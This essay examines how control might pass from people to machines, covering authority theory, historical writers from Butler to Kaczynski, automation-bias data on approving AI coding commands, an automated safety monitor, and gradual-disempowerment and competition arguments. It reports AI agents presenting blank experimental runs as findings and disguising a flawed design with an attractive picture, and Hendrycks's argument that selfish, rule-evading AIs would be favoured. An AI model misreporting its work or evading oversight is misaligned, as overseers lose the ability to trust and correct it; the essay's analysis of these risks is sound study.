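# Whether humanity would willingly hand control to machines, and what would resist it

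## What it means to hand control to machines

Handing control to machines means that actual influence over decisions passes from people to computer systems, across a whole institution or a whole society. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) worry that this could happen gradually, without the revolt usually shown in films and novels. Banks, ministries and armies might let machines make more and more decisions, because the machines decide well or because they are cheap, until people decide very little themselves. The worry is older than the computer, and it is hard to assess, partly because "control" and "voluntary" can each mean several things.

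Automating a task differs from transferring a decision. A bank that has a computer calculate the monthly repayments on a loan automates a task without changing who decides anything, but if it lets the computer choose who gets the loan, it delegates a decision its staff could have made. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers engineers a basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far. It starts from the observation that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and it separates gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A program that only gathers and analyses information leaves the choice to the loan officer, but the distinction is less clear in practice. If the program reduces a forty-page file to one number and she reads only that number,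 it has already made most of the choice for her.

### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors but limited control of it. Top executives may dominate the board, and they in turn often approve their divisions' proposals with little scrutiny.

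The gap between having the right to decide and actually deciding comes from differences in information. In the model, a superior and a subordinate look for a good project among several that seem alike at first, and each may or may not find out what the projects are worth. If the superior finds out, she picks her favourite. If she doesn't, she can still overrule the subordinate, but she does best to accept his proposal as long as their interests overlap somewhat, because choosing blindly could turn out much worse.

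Write E for the probability that the superior is informed and e for the probability that the subordinate is. Her favourite project is worth B to her. His favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far their interests agree. Her expected payoff is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E),

where g(E) is what it costs her to become informed. The subordinate has real authority with probability (1 − E)·e. Suppose, with invented figures, that a loan officer studies one application in ten closely enough to form her own view, and that a scoring program produces a usable recommendation nine times in ten. The program then settles 81 per cent of the cases, although the officer signs every one.

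The same formula implies that a sensible officer will check the program less as it gets better. Extra checking gains her B·(1 − eα) per unit of E, before subtracting the value of her time. That gain falls from 0.75B when e and α are both 0.5 to 0.19B when both are 0.9. Aghion and Tirole add other conditions that shift real authority to subordinates while the superior keeps her formal right to decide, including overload, urgent deadlines and a rule that several superiors must agree before any of them can intervene.

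The theory is about people, and one part of it does not carry over to software. It holds that an organisation gains from giving away formal authority mainly because a subordinate whom nobody can overrule works harder to find things out and is more willing to take the job. A scoring program doesn't need these incentives. By this reasoning, a bank has little to gain from giving the program a formal right to decide, but it may still lose real authority to the program. A society could also lose real authority to machines while every statute and job description still named a person as the decision-maker.

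### Four stages at a bank

A bank might bring in a program to assess applications for small loans. At first the program advises by scoring each application, and a loan officer reads the file and decides. She has formal authority, and she also has real authority as long as she sometimes goes against the score for reasons of her own.

Later **the machine decides with a person's approval**. The program marks each application as granted or refused, and nothing happens until the officer confirms it. Engineers call this having a human in the loop. The officer keeps her formal authority, but how much real authority she keeps depends on how often she knows enough to disagree. With four hundred files a day, she will seldom know enough.

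Then **the machine decides unless a person objects**. Its decisions might take effect after a day unless the officer stops them. She can still block the same loans as before, but doing nothing now lets a loan through instead of holding it up. When the bank required her approval, loans queued up if she was overworked, and customers and managers noticed. Now the loans go through anyway, and an outsider cannot tell whether she read the files.

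In the end **the machine decides alone**, and nobody at the bank looks at individual applications. The directors keep formal authority because they can still change the cut-off score or withdraw the program. How much this authority matters depends on whether the bank still employs anyone who can judge a loan.

The stages describe official arrangements, but a machine can have much more real authority than its official role suggests. If an officer copies the program's score every time, the program is in effect making the decision, even though it officially only gives advice. A machine can also have less, since a program that decides alone, under narrow rules that the directors wrote and regularly revise, may have less real authority than an adviser whom nobody dares to contradict. If most lenders in a country went the same way, and not just one bank, machines would hold real authority over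 who gets credit there, which would be a handover of control.

### Three senses of "voluntary"

Suppose that this has happened. Whether the country agreed to it depends on what agreement means.

The handover might have been a **deliberate collective choice**, in which Parliament debated whether machines should allocate credit, with the whole transfer in view, and voted for it. It might have been **drift**, in which no one ever raised that question and each bank moved from one stage to the next for its own reasons, so that people agreed only to individual steps and never to the whole transfer. Or it might have been **consent under pressure**, in which the directors saw where things were heading and disliked it, but went ahead because a bank that kept its human officers would have lost its customers to cheaper rivals. They could have refused, and their refusal would have been effective, but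 they thought the bank would lose too much.

Seizure by force differs from all of these because refusing does not prevent it. A country that votes no keeps its loan officers, and so does a bank that refuses to automate and accepts ruin. In a seizure, the machines, or people using them, take control despite the refusal or first disable the means of refusing. Deception is harder to classify. Directors who approve a program because of faked test results did not agree to what they got, so this is closer to seizure than to consent.

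Because each kind of consent has its own causes, a person can expect one and rule out another. A poll in which nine citizens in ten rejected government by machine would be good evidence against a deliberate collective choice, but very little evidence against drift, which requires no vote. Someone who trusts auditors and newspapers to notice drift in time may still expect a government at war to give up decisions that it would rather keep. Someone else may discount pressure because they think rivals can agree on common limits, yet still expect drift, since convenience is enough to cause it. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours makes one of these distinctions in *Gradual disempowerment*, which discusses the hypothesis of that name, in which people lose influence over the economy, state and culture step by step as machines replace them there. 80,000 Hours is concerned about an unintentional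 handover that few people would endorse, and treats this separately from the possibility that humanity will one day be happy to cede the future to AI systems it regards as worthy descendants.

### The idea from Butler to Joy

On 13 June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". Butler applied the theory of evolution to machinery and concluded that people were building their own successors, giving them more power and more ability to regulate themselves every day. He expected humans to become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and to be well looked after, since the machines would need people to feed, repair and breed them. He expected no battle, and thought people were already becoming more subservient each day as more of them spent their lives tending machines. The tone is mock-solemn,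 with a joke about a fertile union between two steam engines, but the letter makes a serious argument near its end. Butler calls for the destruction of every machine, then says that if this is impossible, the servitude has already begun and people are "absolutely acquiescent in our bondage". He is describing a drift into servitude, and he treats people's inability to go back as proof of it.

The letter was the first part Butler wrote of what became *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about an imaginary country. In its chapter *The Book of the Machines*, a scholar from that country says that he fears no existing machine, only the speed at which machines are turning into something else. He wants people to check this development while they still can, even if that means destroying advanced machines that he admits are harmless. Here again, the fear is that control will pass to machines by drift,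 and his remedy is a deliberate collective choice, made early, to prevent it.

Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and logician, described how a state could use a machine to obtain consent under pressure. In *Le Monde* of 28 December 1948, he reviewed *Cybernetics*, the book in which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener had founded a science of control and communication in animals and machines. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, points out that the book was barely two months old and that almost no true computer yet existed. The French campaign group Pièces et main d'œuvre reprinted Dubarle's article in *Règne machinal* (2021). Dubarle moves quickly from machines that could run a postal cheque service, and before long a bank, to a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, that would collect data on production, markets and opinion, predict how people would react, and work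 out the most favourable decision. The state that owned it would be the best-informed player in every game and the only coordinator of them all. It could then make every other player choose between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan, without needing violence.

Dubarle doubted that this was close. He wrote that people change the rules of the game as they react to its results, and he cited the Gallup poll's failure to predict Harry Truman's election the month before. As far as he could judge, the predictions could be stable only if most people were unaware enough for skilled players to exploit them, or if people had enough good will to leave decisions to one or a few privileged human leaders.

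In his reply, *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, later revised), Wiener quoted Dubarle at length and denied that the governing machine was frightening for any control it might gain by itself, because it was far too crude. The danger was that one group of people would use such machines to increase its control over everyone else. In that case humans would be seizing control, or something close to it. Machines are no longer as crude as they were then, but the political danger does not depend on how clever they are. A few pages later Wiener came closer to Butler, although he warned readers against taking Butler's foresight too seriously. He wrote that modern people will accept machine-made decisions for their skill without asking much about the motives and principles behind them, and that a machine that learns need not decide as they would have done. People who delegate in this way can gradually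 lose control without choosing to, but Wiener held that they remain responsible.

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk from about 1951 for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*, Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers. They would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so he thought we should expect them to take control at some stage, in the way described in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*. The reference to Butler suggests drift, but Turing did not specify what kind of consent, if any, humans would give. He went straight from ability to control, leaving out a step that is clear from Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority. Superior knowledge gives a subordinate real authority only when somebody with the formal right to decide stops overruling him.

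The best-known statement of drift supplies that step. It comes from *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995), the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others. Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted the passage in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay published in *Wired* in April 2000. He had found it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, where Kurzweil names the author only on the next page. Joy called the crimes murderous but found some merit in the reasoning.

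Kaczynski denies both that people would voluntarily turn power over to the machines and that the machines would seize it. By "voluntarily" he means a deliberate collective choice. He expects that as society grows more complex and machines give better results than people do, people will let them make more of the decisions. Eventually the decisions needed to keep the system running become too complex for any human to make intelligently. The machines are then "in effective control", which is almost exactly how Aghion and Tirole had defined real authority three years before Joy's essay. Nobody can switch the machines off, because everyone depends on them to stay alive. In this passage Kaczynski assumes, without testing either claim, that machine decisions really are better in every area and that people lose the ability to decide and do not rebuild it. If humans do keep control of the large systems,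 he expects a tiny elite to hold it, which is close to Wiener's fear.

Joy took his worries to the computer designer Danny Hillis and asked him about Kurzweil's forecast that humans would merge with robots. Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them, which did not reassure Joy. The two men could agree that the changes would happen this way and still disagree about whether getting used to something amounts to consenting to it.

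### The question in testable form

Whether humanity would willingly hand control to machines is too vague a question for evidence to settle. It becomes manageable once someone specifies which decisions would be handed over, whose consent counts, and how hard it would be to take those decisions back.

For small loans, an investigator can measure how often the officer overrules the program. A low rate proves little by itself, since the program may be right. A better test is to include some plainly wrong recommendations and see whether she catches them, because if she doesn't, she has only formal authority.

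We also need to specify whose consent we mean. The officer, the directors, the voters and the applicants may each have agreed to something different, and the bank did not have to ask the applicants at any of the four stages. A recorded vote on the whole transfer would suggest a deliberate choice. Directors who would stop if their competitors stopped are acting under pressure. If no one in the bank or the ministry can say what share of the decisions machines now make, the transfer probably happened through drift.

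Butler's challenge to smash the machines and Kaczynski's off-switch are all-or-nothing tests of whether people can take back control. For a bank, finer tests would be how many months it would need to return to human judgement, how much money it would lose, and whether it could still find people able to do the work. For any particular field, then, the question is whether those with formal authority over its decisions will let real authority pass to machines, with whose agreement, and how difficult and expensive it would be to take back.

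## How decisions pass to machines one at a time

A manager considering whether to hand a decision to a program usually compares the results she expects from the program with those she expects from a member of her staff. She has no reason to ask what share of her country's decisions machines already make. Control drifts to machines through many choices like hers, so it matters how the comparison comes out and which harms it leaves out.

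### The manager's calculation

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, put an AI into Aghion and Tirole's model of authority. An employer gives the final say either to a human employee or to an AI. At the bank, the employee is the loan officer, who wants slightly different things from the bank, since she might prefer to lend to people she knows. The AI has no interests of its own. E is now the probability that the AI finds out what the options are worth, which costs it nothing, and e the probability that the officer does, which rises with her effort. The AI picks the bank's favourite, worth B to the bank, and the officer picks her own, worth αB. As before, whichever of them has the final say but has found out nothing follows the other's recommendation. The bank can therefore expect

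e·αB + (1 − e)·E·B if the officer decides, and

E·B + (1 − E)·e·αB if the machine decides.

If the officer's effort were fixed, the bank would always gain by letting the machine decide. Who decides affects the outcome only when both the officer and the machine have the answer, and then the machine picks what the bank prefers.

But her effort depends on how often it will make a difference. Her favourite option is worth b to her and the bank's favourite is worth βb, where β, like α, is between 0 and 1. An extra unit of effort gains her (1 − Eβ)·b if she decides and (1 − E)·b if the machine does. She therefore works less hard when the machine has the final say, and in either case she works less hard as the machine improves. Athey and colleagues describe this as the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel". Their main result is that relying on the machine's decisions gives the employer choices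 closer to its own interests but reduces human effort, so the employer has to weigh one against the other.

In an invented example, α is 0.9, β is 0.5, B and b are both 1, and the officer's disutility from effort e is e²/2.

| Chance that the machine knows (E) | Officer's effort if she decides | Bank's payoff | Officer's effort if the machine decides | Bank's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 1.00 | 0.900 | – | – |
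| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.800 | 0.50 | 0.725 |
| 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.900 | 0.10 | 0.909 |
| 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.924 | 0.05 | 0.952 |

A mediocre machine leaves this bank worse off than no machine, because the bank loses more from the officer's reduced effort than it gains from the machine. Once E passes about 0.89, the bank does best to give the machine the final say, and by then the officer has almost stopped looking at files. With these figures, the bank never goes through a period in which a machine advises and a person decides. It would go through one if officers wanted much the same as the bank and worked about equally hard however good the machine was, because the bank would then gain from each improvement in the machine while leaving them in charge.

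Athey and colleagues also find cases in which an employer would want a worse AI than it could have. It might limit the machine's reliability to keep staff alert, or bias the machine towards choices that staff dislike so that they work harder to make the decision themselves. A bank would find either policy hard to justify to its shareholders. Both reasons disappear as the machine approaches perfection, because the employer would then let it decide. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) reaches a related result with a different model, finding that when the human's aims differ from the employer's, removing the human or withholding the algorithm can work better than combining them.

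The model is simpler than the decision a real manager faces. It assumes that everyone knows how good the machine is and that the employee never quits. In the basic version, the machine gives either the right answer or none, so it is never confidently wrong. The model also counts only what the employer and the employee gain, leaving out the people they make decisions about.

### What a human check is worth

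Real machines do give wrong answers, and organisations commonly respond by having someone check them. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a wrong loan decision costs a bank $10,000, that a human check costs $30, and that the check catches half of the machine's errors. If the machine errs with probability p, each check saves the bank on average

0.5 × p × $10,000 = $5,000 × p.

A $30 check is worth paying for only while the machine's error rate, p, is above 0.6 per cent. At an error rate of 2 per cent, the check saves $100 on average. Once the machine improves to 0.5 per cent, the check saves only $25, and a manager watching her budget will stop paying for it, which leaves the machine unsupervised.

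The improvement can even let more mistakes through. Say the bank decides 100,000 applications a year and the machine gets 0.7 per cent of them wrong. That makes 700 errors, of which the officers catch 350. Then the supplier brings the error rate down to 0.5 per cent and the bank drops the checks. Now 500 errors go through instead of 350, yet the bank's yearly bill for errors and checks falls from $6.5 million to $5 million.

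The bank's accounts leave out the applicants' losses. If each wrong decision also costs the applicant $10,000, perhaps because a sound business closes for lack of credit, the check breaks even for the bank and applicants together at an error rate of 0.3 per cent. At 0.5 per cent the check is worth having, but the bank has no financial reason to keep it, because it pays for the check and bears only half the damage.

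The sum also treats errors as independent. Officers misjudge different applicants for different reasons, while one program applied to every file can make the same mistake on all of them. An average error rate of 0.5 per cent could mean 500 wrong decisions every year. It could also mean nineteen years without errors and then one in which the program misreads a change in the economy and gets 10,000 loans wrong, at a cost of $100 million. The expected loss is the same, but the bank might fail only in the second case.

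When banks automate lending decisions with the same program, each makes the others' errors harder to escape. An applicant whom one loan officer wrongly refuses can try another bank, but if that bank uses the same program, she gets the same refusal. No single manager causes much of this harm, and none budgets for it. Even a single firm can delegate more than the quality of the decisions justifies. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) shows in a theoretical model that people will hand some decisions to machines even when human input would have improved them.

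### When approval becomes routine

People who watch a usually reliable machine tend to accept its output without looking for mistakes, which psychologists call automation bias. A checker may therefore catch less than half of the errors when they are rare, although the example assumed the share stays at half however rare they are. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, gives a measure of this tendency. Claude Code is a program that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. It used to ask permission for each risky step by default, and users approved 97 per cent of these requests.

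As with the loan officer, a high approval rate alone proves little, because most of the requests were probably harmless. So Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but about 5 per cent of those shown after fifty or more requests.

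If the loan officer catches 13.6 per cent of errors instead of half, her $30 check costs more than it saves once the machine's error rate falls below 2.2 per cent. If she catches 5 per cent, the threshold is 6 per cent, ten times what it would be if she caught half. An inattentive officer can therefore lose her job to a less accurate machine than an attentive officer would.

Anthropic also ran the same commands past an automated check, a second AI model that blocks risky actions. It stopped 937 of them and missed 116, and the human testers caught only 6 of those it missed. Adding a person to the automated check would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the model's, they should have caught about 16. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people and the model tended to miss the same commands, in which case a human reviewer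 adds less protection than her own catch rate implies.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so the experiment may exaggerate how careless people are when their own files are at risk. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in software that runs without interruption. Its data from real use support the same conclusion, though less firmly. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. Users had chosen their own settings, so differences between the users and their tasks may explain part of that gap.

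In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on several of its plans. Many users were already avoiding requests for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks, and nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules to approve some commands in advance. Those users had delegated knowingly, at least in a loose sense. A user who never changes the settings delegates because the company changed the default, although she can change it back. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can deliberately choose how much autonomy an agent has, separately from how capable it is. If so, part of the drift results from the choices of a few product teams, which are easier to see and contest than those of millions of users.

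Users can also change how they supervise a machine without ceasing to supervise it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and it would leave users with real authority over the work. But people who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the program more from the start, so experience may not explain the difference. An interruption also doesn't show that the user would have noticed a serious error. Of the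 interruptions Anthropic sampled, 32 per cent supplied missing context or corrections, and 17 per cent came because the program was slow, stuck or doing too much.

People also seem to care more about some decisions than others. Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of the plans it put to them, but 3 per cent of its individual permission requests. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) likewise found that people judge separately how much work an AI should do and who should keep the consequential decisions. *Atria Dawn* (2026) asked people about tasks they had completed with AI. A human had made the final choice in 85.5 per cent of decisions about methods. The most common arrangement, used in 55.4 per cent of those decisions, was for the AI to propose options and the human to select one. This leaves the human some real authority, but how much depends on whether she could have thought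 of an option the AI didn't propose. In a third of the tasks, participants said they could not have done their part at all without AI.

### Giving up judgement in private conversations

Away from work, people consult AI systems about their marriages, illnesses and quarrels. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025, for signs that such conversations undermine people's own judgement. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three scales, which measured their potential to distort a user's beliefs about reality, to replace the user's moral judgements, and to take over actions that ought to express the user's values. On the last scale, asking whether a text message is ready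 to send counts as mild, and outsourcing many decisions across different parts of life counts as severe.

Severe cases were rare. In its summary of the study, Anthropic reports them in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for moral judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases occurred in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations on each scale. Rates varied widely by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential on at least one scale, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software.

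In some conversations, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic interest and seemed to send the assistant's wording unchanged. A few later wrote that the message "wasn't me". Anthropic observes that these users asked for verdicts and scripts and accepted them with little resistance, rather than being passively manipulated. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to others. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, but stayed favorable when users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them. Companies that train their assistants on immediate approval may reward the habit of deferring before people discover how it harms them.

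These rates measure something narrower than delegation. Sharma and colleagues do not count deference as harmful in itself, so a user who lets Claude choose her holiday and is pleased with the choice may not appear in the figures. They mostly measured the potential for harm, using an AI model to judge single conversations, so they would miss harm that surfaces later. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether people's behaviour had changed or only the mix of people who send in ratings. The study is good evidence that some people hand over intimate judgements unprompted, but it doesn't reliably show how many will.

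### When the machine outperforms the expert

The case for delegating is strongest where the machine is much better than the person who would otherwise decide. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients by coordinating several AI agents. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, starting from the patient's first complaint and choosing which questions to ask and which tests to order. The IBTimes UK article *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that the system was right in 83.2 per cent of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the physicians in 36.1 per cent. In 325 emergency cases, the system was right in 80.3 per cent and the physicians in 46.8 per cent. The system's tests would have cost between a third and a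 half as much as the physicians' tests.

A human check can do more harm than good even when the machine's error rate is 17 per cent, far above the break-even point in the loan example, and a wrong diagnosis can cost much more than $10,000. This is because the checker can also overrule the machine when it is right. Suppose a physician would correct 30 per cent of the system's wrong diagnoses and reject 10 per cent of its right ones. In a hundred of the difficult cases, she would correct about five wrong diagnoses and reject about eight right ones, so the patients would be better off without her check, even if it were free.

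A hospital would need better evidence before acting on this. The physicians worked alone, but cases this hard usually go to specialists or medical teams, who were not part of the comparison, according to UA.News in *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*. A specialist might correct far more than 30 per cent of the errors. The cases were also simulated, and real patients may need coaxing to describe their symptoms. Microsoft plans to study the system alongside standard care at a Boston hospital. Still, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5 reached 78.9 per cent on the difficult cases with only a short prompt, so most of the advantage over the generalists came from a model not built for medicine. A family doctor who wants a second opinion can use such a model without waiting for her hospital to buy a diagnostic system.

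### What slows delegation

Managers have delegated far less than one might expect if machines did this well at everything. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain the delay by distinguishing progress in AI methods from the products firms build with them, and both from the adoption of those products. Adoption goes as fast as people and organisations change. They compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and the work inside them, which took decades. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but still think human and organisational change will do more to set the pace. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

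The research group Epoch AI found much the same gap when it tried to automate its own work. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and marked the results by the standards it sets for staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models met 65 per cent of those standards on average. That is still a failure, because a person has to find and fix whatever falls short. Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, but none of the six models met the standard on any task.

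Some of the failures came from a lack of tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot write down. In the October test, a model given many examples of Epoch's graphic style still produced a chart too crowded to read. Another model ran an experiment with the limit on answer length set too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the blanks as a finding about the systems it was studying. An experienced researcher would have suspected the set-up, though she might struggle to state the rule she was following.

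The second failure would also have taken some expertise to catch, and that kind of checking costs money. *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, an article in The Decoder, describes the same difficulty in the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on 240 real freelance projects. One AI disguised a flawed architectural model with an attractive generated picture, and a judge had to open the design file to notice. When the organisers tried AI judges instead of human ones, the AI judges scored one model's work almost three times too high.

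Expensive checks may delay a firm's decision to delegate and then hasten the end of supervision. A manager who cannot tell good work from bad doesn't know the machine's error rate, so the cautious choice is to keep her staff. Once she believes the rate is low, the expensive checks are the first she drops. If a check in the loan example cost $300 instead of $30, the bank would drop it at any error rate below 6 per cent.

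### Whether the obstacles last

Gaps in performance have been closing quickly. The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 16.1 per cent of projects in eight months. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Hong and colleagues expect people to hand over more tasks as models fully meet the standard for each one. If so, adoption could come in jumps, because a model that meets 90 per cent of the standard still needs a person on every job, while one that meets all of it may need nobody.

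Reorganisation can delay the handover for longer. A hospital that lets a machine diagnose has to rewrite its procedures, retrain its staff and settle who answers for mistakes, and a better model doesn't speed up any of that. But an institution does most of this work only once. Where the machine is already part of a product that people use all day, there may be almost nothing to reorganise. Anthropic, for example, changed who approves commands in Claude Code by changing a default.

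The need to check a machine's work looks like a more durable obstacle, because better machines also make errors that are harder to spot. Still, it only means that the manager needs someone competent to judge the results, and Anthropic's experiment shows how readily a second machine can do that job when it can recognise the kind of error involved. The delay these obstacles cause may matter a great deal to a society that wants to decide what it will delegate. But once a machine makes a decision well and the manager can tell that it does, they give her little reason to keep making the decision herself.

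In some decisions, the right answer is whatever a person wants. A client who commissions a house can let a machine draw it, price it and check the beams, but the machine can only predict whether she will like it. Participants in *Atria Dawn* kept the final choice in 93.4 per cent of decisions about a task's goals and in 81.9 per cent of those about what would count as an acceptable result.

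## Competition between firms and between states

Competition may make it too expensive for a manager to keep people in charge, even if she wants to. If one bank stops paying officers to check its lending software, its competitors have to do the same, find borrowers who will pay for a human decision, or shrink. Several writers expect the same pressure across the economy and between governments.

### How the argument developed

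In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a slow loss of human control. Trial and error works well for goals that a company can measure quickly, such as profit, but badly for goals it can't, such as whether its customers are better off. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expected machines that pursue measurable goals to gain influence at the expense of human reasoning about what people want. People would get richer for a while, and informed observers would disagree about whether anything was wrong. Some states might try to slow this process, but he thought they would rapidly fall behind economically and militarily.

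Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition would drive the handover. Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some spread faster than others, and he argues that AI systems meet all three conditions. In his scenario, companies check their AI's output carefully at first. After months or years without having to correct it, they drop the checks to save money, and later they give the AI vague goals, a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Companies and countries that resist lose to those that don't. Hendrycks also expects selection to favour selfish machines, since an AI told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it. The handover doesn't depend on selfishness, though, because a bank could lose customers by keeping human checks even if every lending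 program were honest.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gave the hypothesis its name. Its argument, which does not assume that machines seek power, has six steps. Economies, states and cultures now give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue. People keep them that way deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and without trying, because all three depend on human work and thought. If machines take over that work, both kinds of influence weaken. Where an economy or a state already rewards something harmful, machines may pursue the reward more effectively than people did. Damage in one area then spreads to the others, as when companies use their profits to influence laws. If all three move far enough from what people want, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may even be unable to keep themselves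 alive.

They name four incentives for firms to adopt AI. The most obvious is competitive pressure, which puts a firm with strict human oversight at a disadvantage. The second is scale, since a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power but has to wait years for a person to learn a job. The third is gaps in governance. A firm that employs people must pay social security contributions and obey rules on wages and safety, but few equivalent obligations apply to software. The last is anticipatory disinvestment. If young people expect machines to assess loans, fewer of them will learn to do it, and the resulting shortage gives firms another reason to automate. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that long use of AI wears down the mental skills needed to oversee it, so even a bank that keeps its loan officers may get less effective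 oversight from them each year.

Of the four pressures, only competition depends on having a rival. The other three also make machines cheaper or people scarcer for a monopolist, though a government could close the gap in taxes and rules by changing them. Kulveit and colleagues make an argument about incentives but do not measure them, and the machine-learning conference ICML accepted a version of their work as a position paper. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that technological progress will be uninterrupted.

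### Two banks and their checks

Suppose two banks each decide whether to keep human checks on their lending programs, without knowing what the other will do. The figures are invented yearly profits in millions of dollars.

| | Bank B keeps its checks | Bank B drops them |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A keeps its checks | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 12 |
| Bank A drops them | A earns 12, B earns 4 | A earns 7, B earns 7 |

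If only one bank drops its checks, it earns 12, because it saves the officers' wages and takes customers from its rival, whose profit falls to 4. If both drop them, neither gains customers, competition forces them to pass the savings on to borrowers, and both lose money on errors the officers would have caught.

Bank A earns more without the checks whatever Bank B does. It earns 12 instead of 10 if B keeps its checks, and 7 instead of 4 if B drops them. Game theorists call dropping the checks a dominant choice. The same is true for B, so both banks drop their checks, and each earns 3 less than if both had kept them.

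Now suppose a regulator charges 4 to any bank that drops its checks. If its rival keeps its checks, a bank earns 8 by dropping its own and 10 by keeping them. If the rival drops its checks, the bank earns 3 by dropping its own and 4 by keeping them. Both banks therefore keep their checks and earn 10 each, and neither pays the penalty. Any penalty above 3 would have the same effect. With a penalty between 2 and 3, a bank would keep its checks only if it expected its rival to do the same, so two banks that distrust each other could still both drop them. The regulator must also detect when a bank drops its checks. If it catches one offender in four, it has to charge 16 to deter banks as much as a certain penalty of 4 would.

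The game assumes that there are only two banks, that they choose once and at the same time, and that they cannot make a binding agreement. It leaves out the applicants. It also assumes that a bank gains by dropping its checks, so it cannot show that real banks would gain by doing so.

The assumption of a single choice matters most, because real banks face each other every year. Suppose each bank keeps its checks as long as the other does, and drops them for good once it discovers the other has cheated. A bank that cheats gains 2 in the first year and loses 3 in every year after that. Cheating is then unprofitable for any bank that values next year's profit at more than 40 per cent of this year's. For a bank that discounts future profits at 10 per cent a year, cheating would be unprofitable even if the rival took nine years to find out.

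*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique posted on the Alignment Forum, applies the same reasoning to the leaders of the main states and AI companies. There are few of them, they deal with each other repeatedly, and they could use AI to help coordinate. The reasoning is much weaker for an industry with two hundred banks. A bank that drops its checks to punish a cheat also hurts the honest banks, and a new lender that never joined the arrangement has no existing cooperation to lose.

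### Where the pressure weakens

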